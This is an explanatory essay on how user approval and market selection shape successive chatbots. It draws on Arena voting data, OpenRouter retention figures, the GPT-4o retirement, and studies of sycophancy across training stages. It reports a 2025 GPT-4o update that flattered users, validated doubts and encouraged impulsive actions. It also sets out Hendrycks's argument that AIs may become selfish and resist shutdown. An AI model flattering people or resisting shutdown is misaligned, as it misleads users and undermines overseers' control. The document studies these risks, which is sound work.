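People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the developer has changed it, but the people complaining may have changed instead. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs in which both models had stayed the same, such as dated versions that the developer had promised not to alter.

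"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent of the total, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose for every one of them, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. But in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

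Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of a vote. The voter has a minimum standard, r, and sees two answers of quality q_A and q_B. The voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose two models' answers deserve 6 and 5 out of ten. A voter whose standard is 4 will pick the first. If that standard rises to 7, neither answer meets it, and the voter will be less satisfied with both models but still rank them in the same order.

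Because harder questions could have produced the same pattern, Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of each request. This reduced the rise only to 1.63 points a month. Among easy requests in English, the rise was 1.30 points a month. The arrival of more critical voters can't be the whole explanation, because the rise was 1.90 points a month within individual voters who were active for at least a month, although people who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote.

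These checks make a change in the voters the best explanation, but they have gaps. The data contain no text, so the team could not compare verdicts on identical requests. When they looked only at requests flagged as very common, the estimated rise was similar but so uncertain that there may have been no rise. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share.

The cause of the change is less certain. Better models may have raised people's expectations, and voters may have become better at noticing mistakes. The quality of models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of quality from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

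As users' standards rise, more people find an unchanged model's answers unacceptable, even though it answers as well as before and beats the same rivals as often. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023. Yet people rejected answers about as often, with "both are bad" votes making up 19.4 per cent of the whole site's total at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. Standards for Darwin's pears rose in a similar way, and fruit that satisfied a Roman gardener would have disappointed a Victorian one.

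A rising standard among voters can give developers a reason to replace a model sooner, but it doesn't explain why the successor would be more flattering or less cautious. If voters become equally strict with every model, no model gains on another. The direction of change has to come from relative preferences, such as a steady liking for the friendlier of two answers.

It can also mislead a developer that watches its ratings. Of eighteen unchanged models with enough votes to study, seventeen received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, and a company could easily have concluded that it had damaged its product. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's rise from pairs of other models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer can make the same correction by keeping an unchanged model in its tests.

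The data end in August 2024, just before models that reason at length before answering became widely available. Standards may have kept rising since then, but not necessarily at the same pace. The votes also don't show how many dissatisfied people stopped using a model.

### What adoption shows

People may adopt a model because it is good, cheap, fast or already installed. Some of these reasons matter less on OpenRouter, a service offering more than 300 models, because users choose a model for each request and can easily switch. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, up to November 2025.

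Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly traffic in late 2024, but nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model use early in the period, but by the end no single model had more than a quarter. Adoption can therefore move from one model line to another within months, at least among people who can switch easily.

These figures count tokens rather than users, and one company's automated program may use more tokens than thousands of people who chat for a few minutes a day. Aubakirova and colleagues also had no access to the conversations, and relied on OpenRouter to sort a small sample by subject. Programming and technology made up over 80 per cent of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. When someone adopts a model to fix code, we learn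 little about whether they like its manner.

Price is hard to separate from preference even in these data. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, and concluded that price has little effect on demand. But they compared different models, and the better ones often cost more, which could hide a strong effect of price. Changing the price of one model and measuring how many users leave would be more informative.

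### What retention shows

Researchers measure retention by following a cohort, the people who started using a model in the same month. On OpenRouter, about 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active in the fifth month. If the losses were steady, about 83 per cent of the remaining users stayed each month. Later cohorts of the same models had much lower retention.

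Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They argue that some users have a task no existing model can do, and that the first model able to do it keeps those users. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that took part in the study, adds in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* that later users are often only experimenting or already have what they need elsewhere.

If so, early and late cohorts differ because of the people in them, or because of the rivals available when they joined. The model's manner can't easily explain the difference, since both cohorts used the same model. Early users may also stay because they have built software around a model that would be expensive to replace. High retention is therefore weak evidence that people like how a model talks.

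Some people who left DeepSeek's models came back a month or more later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that they had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. Returning for that reason would be stronger evidence of preference than never having left, though a lower price could also have brought them back.

Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort of users that stayed unusually long. Meta had tuned a version of the model to win votes on Arena, but it published a different one, so this isn't evidence that people soon tire of a model built to please them.

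Even a small advantage in retention can change which version most people use. Suppose two versions each start with 10,000 users. The first keeps 90 per cent of its users each month and the second keeps 85 per cent, and nobody new joins. After t months, the first version's share of the remaining users is

0.90ᵗ / (0.90ᵗ + 0.85ᵗ)

| Months | Users of the first version | Users of the second version | First version's share |
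|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 7,290 | 6,141 | 54.3% |
| 6 | 5,314 | 3,771 | 58.5% |
| 12 | 2,824 | 1,422 | 66.5% |

The first version has lost nearly three-quarters of its users, but it now has almost twice as many as the second. New users would reduce this lead. If each version gained 1,000 a month, the first would eventually level off at 10,000 users and the second at about 6,700, giving the first a 60 per cent share. If the second gained 1,500 a month instead, it would eventually catch up, even though it loses users faster.

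So far this has changed only which version people use. It affects the successor if the developer uses retention to decide which version to build on. It also affects the successor if the developer trains on users' chats, because after a year about two-thirds of them would come from the first version, assuming everyone chats equally often.

To find out whether the versions themselves cause the difference in retention, a developer has to assign users to them at random, as Meta did in its trials. Otherwise, the first version may have attracted more loyal users.

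### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some people had become attached to GPT-4o and protested strongly. OpenAI then restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to the new model, particularly when they used GPT-4o to develop creative ideas. They also preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI says this feedback "directly shaped" the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It lists improvements to their personality and help with creative ideas, and new ways to customise ChatGPT, including a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

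On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the improvements were now in place and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to replace it themselves.

After that date, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could still reach it through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other software.

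The figure of 0.1 per cent shows that few people were still using GPT-4o, but not that everyone else preferred its successors' manner. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the percentage refers to them or to all users. By then subscribers had also had several months to get used to newer models, which OpenAI had changed in response to their complaints. We therefore can't infer from the figure how many people missed GPT-4o in August.

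The protest is a different kind of evidence from votes or retention. On Chatbot Arena, a mild preference counts as much as a strong one, whereas people who complain publicly usually care a great deal. A small group can influence a company by complaining, even if most users are indifferent. OpenAI attributes the restoration to "a subset" of paying users, yet says their feedback shaped models that many other people went on to use.

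### Keeping an old model or breeding from it

OpenAI preserved an old model by restoring GPT-4o. It also let people's preference affect a successor when it changed GPT-5.1 because of what they had liked about GPT-4o. It could have done either without the other. Similarly, a man may keep an old pointer for years but breed only from his other dogs, so that his affection for it has no effect on the next litter.

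Companies often preserve models in this sense. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes an option for organisations to keep certain older models for a limited time while they adapt their work to new ones.

OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5.1 took weights or training examples from GPT-4o. Its statement supports only an influence through staff, who learned what people missed about GPT-4o and tried to provide it in GPT-5.1. A breeder who has lost a favourite dog might try to produce another like it from different stock. The old dog would then have influenced the new one's traits without being its ancestor.

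The protesters wanted a particular model back, and they didn't need a plan for later models to want that. OpenAI's response was deliberate. If the company decided before training GPT-5.1 that it should be warmer, and judged candidates by that standard, its selection for warmth was methodical, even though the idea came from users. But OpenAI published its explanation after both successors were in use, so it is weaker evidence than a dated training plan would be.

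Outsiders could check part of the claim by giving the same requests to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at their default style settings, then asking judges who do not know which model wrote each answer which ones are warmer. If the models differed only when someone selected the "Friendly" style, users' preference for warmth would have produced a new option without changing the default manner.

Even a real increase in warmth might not have lasted. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, and old conversations move to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to its help page. OpenAI's account of what it learned from the protest covers only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so it can't show whether the later models kept the warmth.

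People who made their own replacements for GPT-4o could also have been either preserving it or breeding from it. Connecting a private chat program to GPT-4o through the API would have kept the old model in use, while training another model to imitate its answers would have given it a descendant, whether or not OpenAI ever built on it again.

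## Traits that nobody chose

Breeders often change more of an animal than they intend to. Darwin reports in *The variation of animals and plants under domestication* that when fanciers bred carrier pigeons for long beaks, the birds' tongues grew longer too. Pouters bred for long bodies generally ended up with more vertebrae. Highly improved farm breeds matured earlier and got their teeth sooner, so farmers could no longer trust the old rules for telling an animal's age from its teeth.

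A developer can likewise change a model's manner while selecting for something else. The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it was too sycophantic, although the company had never set out to make its model flatter people.

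### Predicting a side effect

Darwin first called these linked changes "correlation of growth", then renamed them "correlated variation" in 1869, according to Darwin Online's comparison of the editions of the *Origin*. He could seldom tell which of two linked parts had changed first, or whether a common cause had changed both. He also set aside cases in which selection preserves first one part and then another, because those parts occur together without being connected. A link can also work against the breeder. For example, cows that gave plenty of milk were difficult to fatten afterwards.

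Geneticists can now predict the size of such side effects. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives what happens to trait y when breeders select for trait x:

CR_y = i_x · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_P(y)

- CR_y is the correlated response, the change in the average of y from one generation to the next.
- i_x is the selection intensity, which is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in x, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individuals spread around the average.
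- h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on.
- r_A is the genetic correlation, from −1 to 1. It describes how closely the inherited parts of x and y go together.
- σ_P(y) is the standard deviation of y among the animals themselves.

The formula depends on the inherited correlation, which may differ from the one a breeder sees. In Walsh's example, the chosen parents are 10 units above average in x and 5 above average in y, and y has a heritability of 0.3. The offspring's y may rise, fall or stay the same, so multiplying 0.3 by 5 to predict a gain of 1.5 units is unreliable. The two traits might be correlated only because some animals had better pasture, which their offspring won't inherit.

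Walsh also gives an example in which protein rose among the selected parents even though direct selection favored less of it, because selection on correlated traits raised it. A rise in a trait therefore doesn't prove that breeders wanted it, or even that they were indifferent to it.

*Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* applies the same formula to beef cattle to predict how selecting for weight or carcass traits would affect whether cows stay in the herd. The calculation assumes a selection intensity of 1.0, about the same as picking the best of four.

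### Picking the best of four

Suppose a laboratory makes four candidate versions for each release and keeps the one that users rate highest. We measure rating and flattery in standard deviations from the candidates' average, and assume that both follow a normal distribution. On average, the best of four is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that rating and flattery correlate at 0.4, a figure invented for illustration. The winner's expected flattery is then

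1.03 × 0.4 ≈ 0.41

standard deviations above the mean. This is the breeders' formula with both heritabilities set to 1, because the next model starts from the winner and inherits all of it. If the spread and the correlation stay the same, flattery rises by 2.06 standard deviations over five releases. The fifth winner would be expected to flatter more than about 98 per cent of candidates like those in the first round.

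This would be hard to notice from one release to the next, because the winner is more flattering than the average candidate only about two times in three. Even after five releases, there is about a one in six chance that the line is no more flattering than it was at the start.

The laboratory can stop the expected rise by ranking candidates on their rating minus 0.4 times their flattery. This subtracts the part of the rating that flattery predicts, so the remaining score is uncorrelated with flattery. The gain in rating is then √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, times what it would otherwise be. A larger penalty makes flattery fall but reduces the gain in rating further.

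| Laboratory ranks by | Rating, per release | Flattery, per release | Flattery after five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +1.03 | +0.41 | +2.06 |
| Rating − 0.4 × flattery | +0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Rating − 0.8 × flattery | +0.70 | −0.41 | −2.06 |

The correction reduces the gain in rating only slightly here because the correlation is modest. If the correlation were 0.8, stopping the rise in flattery would reduce the gain by 40 per cent. The laboratory also has to measure flattery. If its test correlates with true flattery at only 0.7, and the test's errors are unrelated to rating, flattery still rises by about 0.13 per release when the laboratory subtracts 0.4 times the test score.

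In real training, unlike in this model, a successor may not start from the winner. Meta's chatbot, for example, apparently began each version from Llama 3.1. Ratings also depend partly on luck and on features unrelated to manner, which makes the rise smaller.

Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model toward high-scoring answers instead of picking one model out of four, so it might raise flattery by far more than 0.41 standard deviations in one release. The correlation between flattery and ratings is also unlikely to stay constant. People may enjoy a little praise but dislike a lot of it, in which case more flattery would eventually lower the ratings.

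### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to it in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. In post-training, OpenAI uses several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Staff test many small adjustments separately before combining them.

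The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Adding a signal to a combined score can reduce the weight of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

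Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than forty current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH did best. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

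#### What the testers noticed

Before a launch, OpenAI staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talk to it at length, in what they call a vibe check. OpenAI says that some of these testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

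According to both accounts, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests generally looked good, and users in the trial liked the model. The company decided that these good results outweighed the testers' doubts and released the model.

#### Release and rollback

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI later said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

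By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model wasn't acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

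The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG rather than going back further because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG's flattery stayed in use because it came in the same model as abilities that OpenAI wanted.

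Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly fifty cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some cases fell outside the few days when HH was in use, and it is unclear from the count how many of the crises were caused by sycophancy.

#### New checks before launch

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release, and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a launch. Testers' doubts could block a model even if its A/B tests looked good. The company also planned to let volunteers try new versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

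### Applying the tests before and after

Before the rollback, OpenAI was selecting methodically for user approval. It deliberately added the ratings to training and used the A/B tests to choose between candidates. Sycophancy is harder to classify because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it chose HH on other measures.

Users seem to have liked the flattery, though they had no plan for later models. When OpenAI's teams examined how they had trained HH, they concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This makes unconscious selection the best description of how HH won. The A/B test alone couldn't show this, because HH differed from the old model in several ways, and people may have come back for its memory or its better answers.

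If the Slack discussion took place as the employees described, some staff knew before the release that HH flattered people. Selection for flattery was still not methodical, because nobody chose HH for that trait. But in that case OpenAI had less excuse for releasing the model, since it had a warning as well as a written rule.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and could block a release because of it. Rejecting or retraining a later candidate for failing that test would be methodical selection against the trait. GPT-5, released that August, changed in the intended direction, as it was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking.

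The pressure to win users' approval continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that some GPT-4o users still objected to the newest model's colder personality. A laboratory can select against flattery and for daily use at the same time, but if more flattering models also get more daily use, each goal makes the other harder to reach.

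### Was it one engineering error?

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". The comparison partly fits, because the model got worse after OpenAI changed its training, and going back to the previous version removed most of the new problem. Giving user ratings too much weight was an engineering decision, and a sycophancy test might have caught the result.

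But an ordinary bug would probably not have won the A/B test. Users preferred the faulty version, so the company's usual way of finding problems favoured it. An error introduced only in April also can't explain why the March version had the same tendency. According to OpenAI's first account, the company regularly uses thumbs-up ratings to teach its models, so they may have influenced GG as well.

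OpenAI also thinks that several changes contributed, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward signal mattered. The error helps explain why flattery rose so sharply in one update, but users' liking for agreeable answers better explains why the model shifted toward flattery.

### Approval or training data?

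Models might also learn sycophancy from the text and example answers they train on, before anyone asks which answers people prefer. The ideal experiment would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would learn from users' approval, and then test both for sycophancy. The trial of "Love" reactions came close, but the number of Love reactions isn't a measure of sycophancy.

Approval could plausibly produce sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study in which Sharma and colleagues checked whether five AI assistants gave answers that matched users' views or repeated their mistakes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues also found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. Yang and colleagues then tested whether preference training causes the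 trait.

The study used three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training: the base model before post-training, the model after training on example answers, and the model after training on preference data. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of training with verifiable rewards, which are based on software checks of the model's answers.

Yang and colleagues gave each copy three tests. In the first, they challenged the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cited a source. In the second, users described themselves and their beliefs and asked which of two positions the model supported. The third measured how far the model protected users' self-image, for example by avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful assumption, when they asked for advice or described a conflict.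 The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
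| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by about 0.3 points on average. Learning from example answers had a much larger effect on the second and third tests, and raised the self-image scores by 27 to 35 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by nearly 12 points in the last stage, after preference training.

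Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity linked to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each set of training data activated it. In every model, the four sets that activated it most strongly were all collections of example answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove those data caused the behaviour.

#### Giving way to a claim and giving way to an objection

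Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that the share of answers a model changes mixes two things: how strongly the user's claim moves the model, and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measure firmness as the gap between its own answer and the one the user suggests:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

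The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 per cent and a wrong one 10 per cent. A user suggests the wrong one, and the probabilities become 50 and 40 per cent. The gap falls from 2.08 to 0.22, so the push is 1.86. A count of changed answers would miss this shift, because the model still gives the same answer.

Yao and colleagues tested thirteen published models from five lines on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question and gave a professor's opinion more weight than an unreliable person's. But when the user objected only after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model changed its answer after such objections more often than its base model did, even for answers given with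 equal confidence.

This seems to conflict with the first test in the table, where all three models abandoned correct answers less often once they had learned from examples. The kind of objection may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals also gave reasons and citations, so a base model may have given way to their claims, as it does in Yao and colleagues' first test. Nobody has checked this by using both kinds of objection on the same copies.

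#### What this means for GPT-4o

The training-data explanation is strong for chat models in general, because users' ratings can't cause a tendency that a model has before it is trained on them. However, none of the three models in the table was trained on thumbs-up ratings from a mass-market product, so the small effect of their preference training doesn't show that OpenAI's new signal had a small effect. Yao and colleagues also cite a study by Blank and colleagues in which the tendency to give way to objections increased mainly during preference training.

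Example answers can also pass on the effects of earlier selection. If an older model wrote them, and users' approval had made that model flattering, the new model's sycophancy would appear to come from its training data, even though approval had helped produce it in the older model.

Training data alone is a weaker explanation for what happened in April 2025. It can explain why GPT-4o already had some tendency to flatter, but the sudden increase must have come from something that changed between March and April. Fresher data was one such change, so we can't rule out training data, but OpenAI and the employees both put more emphasis on user feedback.

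### Sycophancy in successive models

The newest measurements don't show a steady rise in sycophancy, although it would tend to rise if, as in the worked example, the correlation were the same at every release and nothing corrected for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)* compared many models by release date and found that every one gave users more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136).

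In *The Granularity Gap (2026)*, the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Each generation had more than two thousand scores, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise and fall, but generations 2.0 and 3.0 were statistically indistinguishable. The increase in 2.5 was small by the usual standards and concentrated in certain categories and versions.

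*Verbal tics in frontier language models (2026)* reports that Anthropic's own audit ran about 4,000 automated investigations of each of two recent models, looking for excessive praise, agreement or apology that nothing had prompted. The score fell slightly, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5. These numbers can't be used to compare Anthropic's models with Google's, because the tests and scales differ.

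Developers may be correcting for flattery, as in the second row of the worked example, or people may have learned to recognise flattery, weakening its correlation with approval. A record of the candidates each company rejected, with their ratings and sycophancy scores, would help distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether flattery falls only when the company gives up some approval.

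### Why models said "delve"

Overused words are a less serious example of a trait that developers apparently didn't plan. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) describes research by Yakura and colleagues on the words GPT models overuse. Early versions heavily overused "delve", but later versions did so much less. People also said the word more often after ChatGPT's release, though its use later fell in several kinds of podcast.

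In a randomised experiment, Yakura and colleagues found that people were more likely to use a particular word after an AI had used it in conversation. A model's verbal habit can therefore spread to people. If their speech and writing enter the training data, the habit could return in later models even after a developer has removed it.

Nobody has produced a written standard that called for "delve", or a trial showing that users liked it. Raters may have preferred polished answers, which happened to contain the word, making it a correlated trait. It may also have come from the example answers, with no preference involved. Either way, a developer could probably remove it without losing anything that users valued, which is less certain for flattery.

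The reason for the decline of "delve" in model output is also unclear. Developers may have deliberately trained models to avoid the word, users may have given lower ratings to answers that sounded machine-written, or new training data may have reduced it by accident. Han notes that models began using it less at about the time the public came to associate it with AI, so we can't tell from the timing why people stopped saying it either.

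Evidence about other verbal habits is mostly anecdotal. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* collects reports from people who found Opus 5.5's writing clearer and less formulaic than Opus 5's, but these are individual impressions after short use. Yang and colleagues counted sycophantic answers in each published checkpoint of an open model. Counting favoured words the same way would show whether a habit begins with the pretraining text, the example answers or the preference training.

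## Whether model succession is breeding or natural selection by the market

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) suggested that flattery could help an AI model spread, two years before OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers reward models for answers that people believe are right, so a model may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, saw this as one example of competition acting on AI models much as natural selection acts on animals. If so, traits that help models spread will become more common, even if neither laboratories nor users want them.

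The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people still decide which models have successors. In their view, AI models are domesticated, and domestication needn't make them selfish.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks begins with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which he thinks AI models easily meet. Models vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Later models resemble earlier ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments. Some models spread further than others.

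He supports this with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It is usually written as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a model has, w is how much the model contributes to later ones, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive if models with more of the trait contribute more. The other term covers changes between a model and its successors, such as the effects of new training.

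Suppose one model scores 2 for flattery and another scores 6. If one successor is an exact copy of the first model and three are exact copies of the second, the average rises from 4 to 5. The equation gives the same result whether customers, managers or luck led to the extra copies of the second model, because it has no term for who or what caused them.

Hendrycks's next premise is that competition decides which models spread. He expects companies to hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and to drop their checks after months without a mistake. He thinks companies that refuse will lose to rivals. He imagines one firm telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so he expects that it will generally do better and that others will adopt AIs like it.

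Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. People could read the rules of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of 1997, but they can't inspect the reasoning of the more capable deep learning systems that replaced such programs. This is good evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

The last premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish traits. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals and have more cubs of their own as a result. Hendrycks reasons similarly that an AI that is easy to switch off is less likely to survive than one so tied into a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish even if some developers build unselfish ones, though he calls his detailed scenario speculative.

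Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps something propagate, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He says that an AI often behaves selfishly when it takes over someone's job. By that standard, a good accounting program could be selfish. The claim that AIs will deceive their owners to avoid being shut down is much stronger, because the owners would be trying to prevent the deception.

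### Boudry and Friederich's reply

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich 2024, *Philosophical Studies*) accepts that AI models can meet Lewontin's conditions. But dogs under human control meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by getting rid of aggressive ones. We therefore can't infer from the conditions alone whether a line will become selfish.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The minimal sense covers any process in which some variants leave more descendants for a non-random reason, including breeding. The expectation of selfishness, however, comes from the second sense, blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They report that Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the difference doesn't affect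 whether the conditions for selection hold, but think it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

Boudry and Friederich judge whether AI is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People decided to build GPT-5. GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other models in the wild and copying itself. People can also reject models that seem deceitful or power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe. An army could breed AIs to be lethal, as people have bred fighting dogs, and the AIs would still be domesticated.

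Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that feral AIs, meaning those that reproduce outside human control, would resist being switched off if they competed for survival and resources over many generations.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich take their account of blind and guided selection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a 2009 book, he placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that populations have to varying degrees. Some populations are clear cases of natural selection and others are marginal. Computer viruses are usually marginal because they spread at different rates but don't mutate, and empires are marginal because they grow at different rates but don't have offspring in any clear sense.

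The table compares clear cases with AI models on the features that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

| Feature | Clear cases of natural selection | Lines of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often deliberate, and sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From several models, including competitors' |
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Often nearly exact, so it is unclear how much variation copying errors would supply |
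| What decides success | Conditions that nobody designed | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most, because people can guide how a line evolves by choosing between variants, even if the variants arise at random. We can infer little about selfishness from the other rows. Bacteria, for example, often take genes from unrelated bacteria, yet natural selection still makes them resistant to antibiotics.

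The last row also combines two questions that can have different answers: whether people choose, and whether they foresee how their choices will affect the line. Godfrey-Smith's approach allows for degrees of foresight, but Boudry and Friederich don't say how much foresight a breeder needs.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Competition might make even careful breeders choose badly. Boudry and Friederich respond to this worry by citing two industries that became safer despite competition. Airlines, one of the two, compete for passengers, who care a great deal about safety, so an airline with a poor record risks its reputation. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

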